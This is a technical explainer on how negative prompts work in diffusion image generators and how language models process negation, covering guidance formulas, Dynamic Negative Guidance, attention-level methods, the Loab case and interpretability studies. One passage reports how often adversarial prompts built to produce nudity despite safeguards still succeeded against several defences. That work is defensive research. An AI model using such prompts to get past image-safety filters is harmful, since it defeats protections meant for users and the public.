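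Generation runs this process backwards. The sampler starts with pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise and the sampler removes part of it. Many samplers also add a little new noise. After a few dozen steps, the result is an image that fits the caption. The sampler sets the layout in the early steps and adds detail in the later ones.

If p(x) is the probability density of noisy images at step t, then −ε(x)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) approximates the gradient of log p(x), which is called the score and written s(x). The score points in the direction in which p(x) increases fastest, so removing predicted noise moves x towards more probable images.

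### Guidance with a plus or a minus sign

Conditioning on a caption alone often gives images that follow the caption loosely. Classifier-free guidance strengthens its influence by running the network twice at each step, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt:

s_guided = s(x) + λ( s(x|c) − s(x) )

By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets is the gradient of log p(c|x), where p(c|x) is the probability that the prompt describes x. This gradient points towards images that fit the prompt better. With λ = 1, the formula reduces to s(x|c), the ordinary conditional score. With larger values, sampling roughly follows the distribution p(x)·p(c|x)^λ, which favours images that fit the prompt closely, so the images vary less.

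Reversing the sign gives negative guidance:

s_guided = s(x) − λ( s(x|c) − s(x) )

With λ = 1, the right-hand side equals 2s(x) − s(x|c). This has the same form as the reflection formula 2r − x, with the empty-prompt prediction s(x) as the reference point r. Negative guidance repeats the operation at every step, and the network makes new predictions from each result, whereas an embedding is reflected only once.

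That is the formula for a negative prompt on its own. Usually there is a positive prompt as well, and the negative prompt replaces the empty one. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, write the combined noise prediction as

ε_guided = (1 + w) ε(x, p₊) − w ε(x, p₋)

where p₊ is the positive prompt, p₋ is the negative prompt and w is the strength. Rearranged, this is ε(x, p₊) + w( ε(x, p₊) − ε(x, p₋) ). The sampler starts from the positive prediction and exaggerates its difference from the negative one. Wherever the two prompts lead to the same prediction, the negative prompt changes nothing. In terms of probability, the target is roughly

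p(x) · p(p₊|x)^(1+w) / p(p₋|x)^w

The factor for p₊ keeps the result close to what the user described. A negative prompt alone has no such factor, so only p(x) keeps the result near ordinary images.

### Why a constant push goes wrong

Koulischer and colleagues argue that simply changing the sign gives the wrong target. Negative guidance without a positive prompt aims at p(x)/p(c|x)^λ. If the purpose is to exclude c and leave everything else alone, the target should be the complement:

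p(x)(1 − p(c|x))

Both formulas make images of c less likely, but they affect the remaining images differently. Suppose c is "cat", and one image has a 1% chance of showing a cat while another has a 0.01% chance. The complement multiplies their probabilities by 0.99 and 0.9999, leaving both almost unchanged. Dividing by p(c|x) with λ = 1 multiplies them by 100 and 10,000. Negative guidance therefore shifts probability strongly toward the image less like a cat, although both are acceptable. If p(c|x) is zero for a whole range of images, their weights are infinite, and the formula does not define a valid probability distribution.

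A one-dimensional example shows where such a target can lie. Suppose each image is a single number, with half of them cats, normally distributed around −2, and half dogs, normally distributed around 2, both with variance 1. The function p(x)/p(c|x) peaks at 6, although almost no images lie there and excluding cats should leave the dogs around 2. It is about 3,000 times as high at 6 as at 2. Reflecting −2 through 2 also gives 6. A larger λ moves the peak further out, to 2 + 4λ. If the cats had less than half the dogs' variance, the function would grow without limit and would not define a valid distribution even at λ = 1.

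The gradient for the complement shows how to correct this. Writing p for p(c|x), the chain rule gives

∇ log(1 − p) = −( p/(1 − p) ) ∇ log p

Ordinary negative guidance uses −λ ∇ log p, with a constant λ. The correct formula multiplies the same direction by the odds p/(1 − p). In the cat and dog example, the push away from cats is 4(1 − p) with the constant weight and 4p with the correct one.

| p(c\|x) | Factor p/(1 − p) | Constant push, λ = 1 | Corrected push |
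|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 3.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

The constant push is strongest when the image is already almost certainly a dog and nearly vanishes when it is probably a cat.

Koulischer and colleagues ran a similar one-dimensional experiment, in which they could calculate p exactly at every step. Guiding away from one group of points with the corrected factor gave the same distribution as guiding towards all the others. Constant negative guidance completely failed to reproduce it. They caution that the failure may not be as serious in high-dimensional spaces, and that negative prompts have proved useful in practice. The positive prompt usually used with a negative one probably helps, since it favours images that people would recognise.

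For real images, p is unknown. Koulischer and colleagues propose Dynamic Negative Guidance, which estimates it during generation. The estimate starts low. After each step, the method updates it by Bayes' rule, based on whether the general prediction or the prediction for the unwanted concept was closer to the new noisy image. In tests on small images of animals and vehicles, with one class forbidden at a time, the method kept the other classes better balanced than constant guidance did when both produced few forbidden images.

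Another experiment used five prompts in Stable Diffusion 2. For "English breakfast", one negative prompt was "an egg" and another was the unrelated "the view of a skyline". Constant guidance changed the picture even when the negative prompt was the skyline, while dynamic guidance left it nearly unchanged. The experiment measured how much the images changed but did not use an object classifier to check whether the egg was gone, so it is better evidence that dynamic guidance avoids unnecessary changes than that it removes unwanted objects.

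### When a negative prompt takes effect

In 2024, Ban and colleagues studied how the effect of a negative prompt develops over the 30 steps Stable Diffusion 2 took to generate each image. They examined the network's cross-attention layers, where each region of the image draws information from the prompt's words. When "glasses" was in the positive prompt for a picture of a woman, the regions that responded to the word were on her head within the first four steps. When it was the negative prompt, this did not happen until the eighth step. The network processes the two prompts separately, and they affect each other only through the noisy image, so the negative prompt cannot match the face until the positive prompt has begun to produce one.

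They then measured the ratio of attention on the negative word to attention on the most closely related positive word, using ten prompt pairs and ten random starting points. For nouns such as "glasses", the ratio peaked at about step 5. For adjectives, it levelled off at around step 10, once there was an object for the adjective to describe.

Ban and colleagues propose that a negative prompt removes an object when both prompts predict it in the same place and the subtraction cancels it. Their evidence includes one successful and one failed attempt to remove a potted plant. In the successful case, attention reached the plant between steps 4 and 7. In the failed case, it reached the right corner only at step 8, when the plant was almost complete, and the negative prompt altered only fine details. These are selected examples, so they illustrate the explanation more than they test it.

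A negative prompt can also create the object it names. Ban and colleagues started with a positive prompt that produced a person without glasses. When they applied "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps, the final image had glasses, an effect they call reverse activation. Subtracting a shape from a plain background leaves the same outline as adding it, so early negative guidance can leave a faint trace of the object. The network then treats this trace as part of an image and predicts more of the object. Continued subtraction would normally cancel the object, but the subtraction ends when the negative prompt is removed.

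To test this account, they projected the positive noise prediction onto the negative one for five prompt pairs, with ten starting points each. As they expected, the component along the negative prediction was larger when the negative prompt was active. They also attribute some of the effect to momentum, because successive noise predictions had cosine similarities of up to 99.5% during the first 25 steps. This evidence is weaker, because neighbouring steps start from nearly the same noisy image, so their predictions would be similar anyway.

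The delay suggests leaving the negative prompt out of the earliest steps. Removing an object took about ten steps of negative guidance when it started at step 1, but only about four when it started at step 6. Starting after step 11 did not remove the object at all. Ban and colleagues therefore applied the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15 and tested this on 1,000 prompts from each of six datasets. According to GPT-4V, an AI model used as the judge, the shorter window removed the object in about 54% of cases, and using the negative prompt throughout removed it in 63%. (Their table's caption swaps these figures, but the 85% ratio they report fits only this reading.) GPT-4V also judged the shorter window's images closer to the original in 83% of comparisons. Even when used throughout, a negative prompt, which avoids the word "no", left the unwanted object in more than a third of the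 images.

Dynamic Negative Guidance produces a similar schedule without a fixed window. Its estimate of p is low at first, and its push becomes strong only once the unwanted concept starts to appear.

### Models that need only a few steps

Standard negative prompts work poorly in many newer generators, which are trained to imitate a slower model and produce an image in only one to eight steps. In a slow model, the positive and negative predictions differ only a little at each step, so their difference can isolate the unwanted feature. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) explain in *Normalized Attention Guidance* that in a few-step model, each prediction leads almost directly to a finished picture, and the two pictures can have completely different layouts. Subtracting one prediction from the other then produces severe visual artefacts.

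*Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2024) measured the failure on a small set of prompts, with 100 images per model. In one-step generation with FLUX.1-schnell, the unwanted feature was absent from 44% of images without a negative prompt and from 0% with standard negative guidance. It was absent from 99% with the paper's alternative method, which performs the subtraction inside the cross-attention layers, before the network has formed a picture.

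In cross-attention, each image region has a query vector, and each prompt token has a key and a value. The match between query and key determines how much of the token's value the region receives. Let Z₊ be the total a region receives from the positive prompt and Z₋ the total from the negative prompt. Nguyen and colleagues replace Z₊ with Z₊ − αZ₋.

This subtraction can produce vectors unlike any that the later layers received in training, and image quality then collapses. Chen and colleagues add two limits to keep the result in the familiar region, the part of the activation space that ordinary inputs reach. Their method first computes

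Z̃ = Z₊ + φ(Z₊ − Z₋)

Normalized Attention Guidance then shrinks Z̃ if its size exceeds a fixed multiple of the size of Z₊, and averages the result with Z₊. Without these two limits, quality dropped rapidly once φ exceeded 5, but with them the images kept their structure even at φ = 20. The method improved standard quality scores for seven models that used between 1 and 25 steps. The negative prompt in those tests was always "Low resolution, blurry", so the scores are weak evidence of how reliably the method removes an object.

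Value Sign Flip, the method of Guo and Du, varies the strength across the image. It places the tokens of both prompts in one attention calculation and multiplies the negative prompt's values by −α. If W is the share of attention that a region gives to the positive prompt, the region receives

Z = W Z₊ − α(1 − W) Z₋

With α = 3.3, one of the paper's settings, a region of empty sky with W = 0.99 has 0.033Z₋ subtracted, while a region that is starting to look like the unwanted object, with W = 0.5, has 1.65Z₋ subtracted. As with the factor p/(1 − p), the subtraction is large mainly where there is something to remove.

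Guo and Du leave the keys unchanged. Reversing the sign of the negative prompt's whole embedding instead had almost no effect. They suggest that this reverses the keys as well as the values, so the prompt matches the regions that least resemble the unwanted object and the subtraction happens in the wrong places. If so, the network has to recognise the concept in its ordinary form before it can suppress it.

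The comparison used 200 difficult prompt pairs, such as a bicycle with "wheels" as the negative prompt. An AI judge gave each image two scores from 0 to 1, one for avoiding the unwanted part and one for how good the image looked.

| Method | Avoidance | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No negative guidance | 0.195 | 0.968 |
| Standard guidance, 28 steps | 0.300 | 0.956 |
| Subtraction in attention (Nguyen and colleagues) | 0.380 | 0.867 |
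| Normalized Attention Guidance | 0.220 | 0.968 |
| The same, adjusted for stronger avoidance | 0.320 | 0.901 |
| Value Sign Flip, adjusted for quality | 0.420 | 0.986 |
| Value Sign Flip, adjusted for avoidance | 0.545 | 0.952 |

The method of Nguyen and colleagues removed nearly everything in their own test but succeeded in only 38% of cases here. Essential parts are evidently much harder to remove than optional ones. The best setting of Value Sign Flip failed on almost half of the images, while GPT-4o, a closed model, scored 0.705. Qwen-Image, another open model, scored 0.100 with the negation in the main prompt and 0.190 with a separate negative prompt. The judge is not fully reliable, since Guo and Du (2025) report in an appendix to an earlier version of the paper that it agreed with human labels on avoidance 85% of the time in a small sample.

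### Removing only the excess

The factor p/(1 − p) is very sensitive to errors when p is close to 1. It rises from 99 at p = 0.99 to 999 at p = 0.999, so a tiny error in the estimate can change the push tenfold. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Removal Guidance* that implementations have to cap p for this reason. They also argue that p is poorly defined for open-ended text. With ten image classes, the complement of "truck" is the other nine, but all the possible pictures without violence don't form a single coherent alternative to "violence".

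Their method replaces p with a measure of how strongly the current predictions resemble the unwanted concept. With c for the user's prompt, c₋ for the negative prompt and ∅ for the empty one, the measure builds on

‖ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)‖² − ‖ε(x, c) − ε(x, c₋)‖²

This term is large when the prediction for the user's prompt is closer to the prediction for the unwanted concept than to the one for the empty prompt. The method sums these terms over the steps so far and adds an estimate based on the predicted final image. If the total is below a threshold τ, the method makes no correction. Otherwise, it computes the smallest change along Δ = ε(x, c₋) − ε(x, ∅) that brings the total down to τ. This resembles the projection that removes a concept from a search query, but it removes only the excess above τ. In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply the correction by a factor greater than 1 because this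 worked better.

They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts that other researchers had designed to produce nudity despite safeguards. The first three rows of the table give the percentage of images that a detector classified as unsafe. The last row gives the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the images for ordinary prompts differ, as a group, from the unmodified model's images. Lower is better in every row.

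| Test | No defence | Constant negative prompt | Dynamic Negative Guidance | Concept Removal Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D prompts | 85.4 | 33.8 | 22.5 | 2.6 |
| UnlearnAtk prompts | 65.5 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 5.9 |
| MMA-Diff prompts | 94.9 | 45.3 | 13.9 | 16.4 |
| Change to ordinary images | – | 51.7 | 56.0 | 36.1 |

A constant negative prompt missed many unsafe images and changed harmless ones, as the analysis by Koulischer and colleagues would predict. Concept Removal Guidance did better on both counts. It also worked on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, where 6.0% of the P4D prompts still succeeded. It was less effective against violence, where 25% to 30% of the hostile prompts still produced violent images. It also depends on the wording of the negative prompt, which for nudity was a list of seven terms. Choi and colleagues expect that subtle or adaptive prompts could still get past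 it.

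## What appears when an image model is asked only for an opposite?

Some generators have accepted a negative prompt on its own, which gives the sampler something to move away from but no target. The best-known result is Loab, a woman's face that the artist Steph Maj Swanson found in April 2022 and made famous in a Twitter thread that September. Two years later, researchers turned this kind of request into a procedure and tested it on more than 200 prompts.

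### How Swanson found Loab

Swanson, who posts as Supercomposite, was experimenting with negative prompt weights. She typed "Brando::-1", where the number after the colons is the weight, to get a picture as unlike Marlon Brando as possible. The generator produced what looked like the logo of an imaginary company called "DIGITA PNTICS", as PC Gamer's *AI image generator births the horrific 'first cryptid of the latent space'* recounts. She then typed "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1" to see whether the opposite of the logo would be Brando, and got several pictures of the same devastated-looking older woman with red triangles on her cheeks.

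Waite's *Loab* (2022) describes four of these pictures, each with a different background. Most looked fairly normal. One resembled an album cover, and its title gave Loab her name. ScienceAlert gives a slightly different sequence, in which Swanson ran the prompt again and the woman appeared again beside the word "loab".

Swanson then gave the generator a picture of Loab together with a friend's picture of a glass tunnel surrounded by angels, and no text. The blends were full of gore. When she blended the results with other pictures, Loab's features kept returning, sometimes after disappearing for a few generations. An image prompt steers the generator toward something similar to the picture supplied, so Loab's persistence in these blends is not evidence about negation. Max Read, a journalist who discussed the thread in a newsletter that week, thought it unsurprising that bits of a creepy-looking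 woman survive when someone keeps feeding her picture back in. He also pointed out that many of the unsettling figures in the thread do not look much like Loab.

Swanson made one comparison, telling PC Gamer that most celebrities' faces become more distorted after going through an image prompt, while Loab stays much the same for several generations. This might mean Loab has an unusually stable place in the model, but the model had also generated Loab's face itself, so it could presumably draw that face again, whereas it may never have been able to draw a given celebrity well. People also notice small errors more easily in a face they know. A fairer comparison would use another invented woman, generated from an ordinary prompt.

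### What the Loab images can show

Swanson never named the generator. She told Vice that Loab existed in several models (*Why Does This Horrifying Woman Keep Appearing in AI-Generated Images?*), but said to PC Gamer that she hadn't "experimented extensively" with this. She guessed that the models might share CLIP or a training dataset. Pfefferkorn and Sunde (2023), in *'Haunted' AI*, note that without the generator's name, it is hard to explain how the images arose.

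The double colon is Midjourney's notation for weights, although Swanson has not confirmed that she used Midjourney. According to Midjourney's *Multi-Prompts & Weights*, the weights in a prompt must now add up to a positive number, so "Brando::-1" on its own produces an error. In SVSUKE's forum thread *LOAB :: -1" in the flesh*, one user could not generate Loab with Midjourney or Stable Diffusion. This is weak evidence, because the user may have typed her name, which the original prompts did not contain. Still, nobody can repeat the experiment exactly without knowing the model, its settings and the random starting noise.

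Swanson told The Mary Sue, in *Meet Supercomposite, Creator of The AI Demon Loab*, that she had not retouched the images in the main part of the story. She chose which ones to post from a collection of at least a thousand. She also decided herself which figures were Loab, and viewers do not all see the same thing in the pictures. Pfefferkorn and Sunde, for instance, describe the first posted image as an androgynous figure with stubble.

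A more basic problem is that only one negated prompt led to Loab. Swanson reported two negations, one that produced a logo and one that produced Loab, and all of Loab's later appearances came from blending images. The case therefore doesn't show two different negations producing the same result. The four original pictures came from the same words and presumably from different random noise. Their similarity suggests that this negation left little room for variety, but not that Loab lies opposite many concepts.

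The second negation also failed to undo the first. A second reflection does undo the first, since 2r − (2r − x) = x, and in logic "not not Brando" is Brando. But Swanson negated a four-word description of one picture unlike Brando, a logo, rather than "not Brando" as a whole. Almost everything is unlike a logo, so a picture of nearly anybody, including Brando, would have satisfied the second prompt.

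### Diffusion-negative sampling

Desai and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling*, studied negation without a positive prompt more systematically. They first looked for the noise prediction most unlike the one for a prompt p. Among vectors of the same length, the farthest from ε(x, p) is −ε(x, p). Sampling with this vector would favour whatever has the lowest probability under p, including things that are not recognisable images, and the target would usually not be a valid probability distribution. Predictions for all prompts also have much in common, because they all estimate the noise that is actually in the picture, so reversing the whole vector would make the sampler add noise when it should remove it.

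Desai and Vasconcelos therefore required the result to remain a plausible image. This leads back to negative guidance without a positive prompt, written here with noise predictions and a strength s:

ε_guided = ε(x, ∅) + s( ε(x, ∅) − ε(x, p) )

They call sampling with this formula diffusion-negative sampling. Any generator with a box for negative prompts can already do it. Desai and Vasconcelos write the general rule for a positive prompt p₊ and a negative prompt p₋ as

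ε_guided = ε(x, ∅) + s( ε(x, p₊) − ε(x, p₋) )

Leaving p₊ empty and using p as p₋ gives the formula for diffusion-negative sampling. In the more common rule, where the negative prompt replaces the empty one, the same substitution gives

ε(x, p) + s( ε(x, ∅) − ε(x, p) ) = ε(x, ∅) + (s − 1)( ε(x, ∅) − ε(x, p) )

The operation is the same, but its strength is s − 1. At a guidance scale of 7.5, for example, the sampler moves away from p with strength 6.5.

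In the main example, the prompt describes a woman in a black dress on a red carpet, wearing a ring. Stable Diffusion's negative image for this prompt shows a white house with a garage and grass in front. One picture isn't enough to tell whether white appears as the opposite of black, and green grass as the opposite of a red carpet, or whether these matches are coincidences. No such pairing explains the garage.

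### Using the strange opposite as a negative prompt

Desai and Vasconcelos used these images to write negative prompts. Their method, diffusion-negative prompting, first generates the negative image for p. A person or a captioning model then describes that image, and the generator receives p as the positive prompt and the description as the negative prompt. In the example, the original prompt alone had produced distorted hands and rings. Adding "a white home with a garage and grass in the front yard" as the negative prompt gave a better picture of the woman.

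They tested this on 150 prompts that combined two objects or animals, 45 prompts about people and 25 about hands, with 32 random seeds for each prompt. The captioning model BLIP-2 generated the descriptions. For a sample of 350 prompt–seed pairs, crowd workers compared the images made with and without the extra negative prompt. The table gives the percentage of judgments that favoured each version. In the remaining judgments, the workers found no clear winner.

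| Prompts and generator | Fits prompt better: without | Fits prompt better: with | Looks better: without | Looks better: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects or animals, Stable Diffusion | 18.9 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 63.8 |
| Two objects or animals, Attend-and-Excite | 30.1 | 53.0 | 33.1 | 59.5 |
| People, Stable Diffusion | 27.6 | 58.0 | 29.0 | 65.8 |
| Hands, Stable Diffusion | 20.5 | 59.7 | 22.5 | 69.4 |

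The extra negative prompt helped even with Attend-and-Excite, a version of Stable Diffusion designed to avoid leaving out one of the objects in a prompt.

Automatic scores improved less. For two-object prompts in Stable Diffusion, the CLIP similarity between the image and the object it showed less clearly rose from 0.242 to 0.258. CLIP may measure some of the improvements poorly, since Desai and Vasconcelos point out that it can fail to detect distorted hands.

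The raters compared the method with using no negative prompt, so their preferences alone can't show that the captions had to come from negative images. Any negative prompt might have helped. Desai and Vasconcelos report that their method also did better than both random negative prompts and a standard list of words to avoid, which makes this less likely. The strange pictures therefore seem to contain some information about what the generator treats as contrasting with a prompt.

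### Is there a "semantic gap"?

Desai and Vasconcelos attribute the strange pictures to a semantic gap between people and diffusion models. They argue that a model's representation of concepts only roughly approximates a person's, so the most effective negative prompt may not be anything a person would call the opposite. Even an obvious negative prompt, "flying" for an airplane standing on a runway, helped with some random seeds and not with others. They could think of no natural opposite for "a cat and a dog", and after several attempts arrived at "brown" and "ugly".

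Their evidence shows that the model's negative images differ from what people expect, but some of the difference probably comes from what the model is asked to do. The formula favours images that are plausible in general and improbable given p. Someone asked to search a large pile of photographs for the one least like a woman on a red carpet might well pick a house. On hearing "not a woman in a black dress", the same person would more likely think of a woman in another dress or a man in a suit, because everyday negation tends to bring close alternatives to mind, as Kruszewski and colleagues found. Diffusion-negative sampling has no term that keeps the topic fixed, so even a model with entirely human concepts could produce a house.

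### A negation that did come back

Desai and Vasconcelos also tried the round trip that Swanson had attempted. They generated negative images for several prompts, had a person caption the images, and used each caption as a negative prompt with an empty positive prompt. The resulting images matched the original prompts.

The formula shows when this should work. Suppose that the caption n leads to exactly the reflected prediction, ε(x, n) = 2ε(x, ∅) − ε(x, p). Negating n then gives

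ε(x, ∅) + s( ε(x, ∅) − ε(x, n) ) = ε(x, ∅) + s( ε(x, p) − ε(x, ∅) )

The right-hand side is ordinary guidance towards p. The round trip therefore depends on how closely the caption's prediction approximates this reflection at each step. A full description of a picture may come close enough, but "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo" evidently did not lead back to Brando. The starting noise may also matter, since the return trip would have been easier from the same noise as the outward trip than from new noise.

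Desai and Vasconcelos chose prompts that Stable Diffusion already handled well and show only a few examples, so the success rate is unknown. But at least in these examples, the negative images must have kept something specific to each prompt. If two prompts had shared an opposite, such as the same house, one caption of that house could hardly have led back to both.

### Do different negations share a destination?

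Desai and Vasconcelos did not measure how similar the negative images for different prompts were. The nearest later measurement is in Takagi and Sugiyama's *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026), which examines how much variety remains after a single negation. Their artificial data had 12 clusters of points in three dimensions, three of them forbidden. An ideal sampler would avoid those three and cover the other nine. They drew 1,024 samples with the same negative guidance formula and repeated the experiment 50 times with new arrangements of the clusters.

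Without guidance, the average probability that a sample belonged to a forbidden cluster was 0.253. Negative guidance at strength 1 reduced this to 0.018, close to the ideal sampler's 0.012, but the samples gathered in only a few of the nine permitted clusters. Their overall distribution was worse than with no guidance. Takagi and Sugiyama measured this using the Wasserstein distance, which indicates how far the samples would have to move to match the correct distribution. It was 1.5 for the ideal sampler, 3.6 without guidance and 20.5 with negative guidance.

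This resembles the four pictures of Loab, in which one negated prompt repeatedly gave the same face. The few surviving clusters are like attractors in the strict sense, because the same procedure leads many random starting points to them. The experiment does not test for attractors in the looser sense, where negations of unrelated concepts would lead to the same place. It also used three-dimensional data, not pictures.

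Unrelated prompts can also produce similar images when Midjourney does not recognise a word. For *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) entered 130 prompts, including invented names, misspelled words and words in Finnish and Tagalog. They sorted the 520 resulting images by eye and found ten motifs that recurred across unrelated prompts, among them a woman with a bird in place of a hat. All these prompts used the same random seed, which could make the images more alike, so stronger evidence comes from a second analysis of 757,728 images that users had generated. The researchers grouped these by the similarity of their CLIP embeddings, discarded groups whose prompts shared words or meanings, and still found near-identical images from unrelated prompts.

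These prompts contained no negative weights, but the results suggest another possible explanation for Loab. "DIGITA" and "PNTICS" are the kind of garbled words that can produce a default image. If a model cannot interpret a prompt, its prediction for that prompt may be close to its prediction for an empty prompt. The difference in the formula is then close to zero, so the sampler produces roughly what it would have with no prompt. This can't be the whole explanation, since "skyline" and "logo" are ordinary words.

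The same grouping method would work for negation. A researcher could negate several hundred unrelated prompts, vary the random seed, and look for groups of similar images. They would also need control images, made from an empty prompt with the same seeds, to tell a shared opposite from the model's default.

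## How do language models process "not" and "the opposite of"?

Image generators can subtract a concept because the user types it into a separate box. A language model usually receives a negation as part of ordinary text, so its layers have to combine "not" with the words it applies to. For "the opposite of", the model also has to produce one particular word, not just avoid another. Researchers have traced both operations inside language models and found that neither reverses the sign of a concept's vector.

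### Models often repeat the excluded answer

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested models with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid is a good answer. They took questions about facts, invented worlds and pictures from six existing benchmarks and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They discarded about 17% of the negated questions as ungrammatical, ambiguous or changed in meaning, which left 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions.

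They asked each model both questions separately and kept only the cases where it answered the plain question correctly. The table shows how often the model gave the same answer to the negated question in these cases. The last column covers the cases where the answer changed and shows how often the new answer was at least of the right kind, such as a city.

| Model | Repeated the original answer (%) | New answers of the right kind (%) |
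|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 60.9 | 94.3 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 52.6 | 96.8 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 37.4 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.1 | 87.2 |
| OLMo 3-7B | 54.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7 | 95.3 |

The two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did no better than the largest Gemma, although stronger closed models now exist. Results varied widely with the type of question. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated 26% of its correct answers on one set of questions about photographs, but 65% on a set that required reasoning about an invented world.

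Some of these repetitions may occur because the model treats the "not" as a mistake and answers the question the user probably meant, since people rarely ask what is *not* the capital of Spain. The benchmark cannot distinguish this from a failure to process "not".

When the models changed their answers, the new answers were nearly always on topic. "Paris", for example, is a close alternative to "Madrid", the kind that Kruszewski and colleagues found people prefer.

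On average, the six open models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had initially given it a higher probability, even though knowing the right answer should make it easier to avoid. The strength of this pattern varied between models.

Models also tend to give the same answer to many negated questions of a given type, which Yoon and colleagues call negation bias. A model that usually answers "Paris" would be right when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" but wrong when asked the same question about France. When questions were negated, Gemma 3-12B changed its answer in 34.2% of cases where its original answer was also its most common answer to negated questions, compared with 53.2% of other cases. The difference went the same way in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark. This comparison is partly circular, because an answer that a model often keeps after negation is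 more likely to become its most common one. Measurements inside the models give better evidence for the bias.

### A shared signal for "not"

In a language model, as in CLIP's text encoder, attention heads pass information between tokens, and neurons in the feed-forward layers process each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the token's vector. After the final layer, the last token's vector determines a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

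Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of "not" through Gemma 3-12B, using questions that the model had answered with a suitable alternative. They replaced the information passing between particular tokens with that from the same question without "not", and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the original answer. In layers 8 to 11, "not" mainly affected the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". Those words, along with others in the prompt, then affected the last token in layers 22 to 25. The direct route from "not" to the last token had almost no influence.

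At the last token, the researchers computed the difference between the two activations for each pair:

Δh = h(negated question) − h(plain question)

They then averaged these differences to get a single vector d. At layer 22, the individual differences had a mean cosine of 0.853 with d. "Not" therefore moves the activation in much the same direction whether the answer is a city, a sport or a colour. Because so many questions share this direction, it cannot specify that "Madrid" is the answer to avoid and can only change what the later layers do with the rest of the prompt.

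To test whether the model uses this direction, they subtracted d from the last token's activation for a negated question. Near layer 25, this restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases and moved the outputs of later layers towards their values for the plain question. The effect was much weaker in other model families. With one fixed layer per model, the subtraction increased the share of original answers by 37 percentage points in Gemma 3-12B and 26 in Gemma 3-4B, but by only about 10 in Qwen3.5-9B and almost nothing in Llama 3.1-8B. The fixed layer was not the best one for Llama, which may explain part of the gap.

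### From "Madrid" to "Paris"

Once the signal reaches the last token, later attention heads retrieve less of the original answer. For plain questions, one head in layer 31 of Gemma 3-12B directs about 36% of its attention to words such as "Spain", which determine the answer "Madrid". That share falls to 8.6% when the model avoids "Madrid". Other heads attend more to "the capital of" and support many cities without consistently favouring one.

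The model's tendency to answer with a particular city comes largely from neurons in the feed-forward layers. These neurons tend to promote the same few candidates within a category, even when the original answers differ. Yoon and colleagues also found directions in activation space that control which answer in a category the model is most likely to give. Negation moved activations in a similar direction for all questions in the category, and moving them further in that direction made the model's most common negated answer more likely. This supports negation bias without relying on comparing repetition rates.

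The neurons promote "Paris", but much of their effect comes from suppressing "Madrid". Setting 256 of them back to their values for the plain question typically made the original answer nearly 60 times as likely and cut the alternative's probability to about a twelfth. Doubling the change that negation had caused in them reduced the original answer's probability by a factor of about 3,900 and the alternative's by a factor of only about 3.

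The same mechanism was active in the failures, but more weakly. When Gemma repeated its answer, the head in layer 31 still directed 17.2% of its attention to words such as "Spain". In 606 such failures, removing what five retrieval heads took from those words altered only about 5% of the answers, while doubling the change in the 256 neurons altered about 41%.

This could explain why models repeat confident answers more often, because a fixed amount of suppression may not overcome a strong preference. But the evidence for this explanation is incomplete. In all four models examined, the retrieval heads supported the original answer no more strongly in failures than in successes.

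### Teaching a model to avoid its own answer

Yoon and colleagues used these findings to design a training method that exaggerates the effect negation already has. It sets the target logits for a negated question to

logits(plain) + β( logits(negated) − logits(plain) )

Image generators use this formula for guidance. Here, the plain question is the reference point. The strength β starts at 1 and increases until another answer leads by as much as the original answer led on the plain question.

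For example, suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 10 and "Paris" 4 for the plain question, while the negated question gives 7 and 6, so "Madrid" still wins. Negation reduces its lead by 5, from 6 to 1. Reversing the original lead therefore requires 6 − 5β = −6, which gives β = 2.4. The target logits are then 2.8 for "Madrid" and 8.8 for "Paris". A more confident original answer leads to a stronger correction.

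The researchers trained Gemma 3-12B on questions from the PopQA benchmark, using this method and three standard ones. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the original answer. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a given alternative, and preference optimisation trains the model to prefer the alternative to the original. The table gives results for new PopQA questions. Diversity is the share of answers that differ from the most common one for that type of question.

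| Training | Changed answer (%) | Right kind of answer (%) | Diversity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 99.7 | 90.9 |
| Exaggerated negation | 96.6 | 99.9 | 86.5 |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95 | 54.0 | 75.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8 | 100.0 | 8.0 |
| Preference optimisation | 100.0 | 42.8 | 73.6 |

Unlikelihood training nearly eliminated repetition, but almost half of the new answers were no longer of the right kind. Supervised fine-tuning kept the answers on topic but made them nearly all the same, even though the training alternatives varied. For each type of question, the most common answer accounted for about 92% of replies on average, so it was an attractor in the loose sense. The exaggerated negation avoided both problems and raised the rate of changed answers on the five other benchmarks from 46.9% to 85.0%.

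### Constructing "not Y"

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account of how models handle "not". The researchers studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", built from 162 questions in four templates. For each prompt, they compared the logits of two possible answers, one correct with "not" and the other correct without it.

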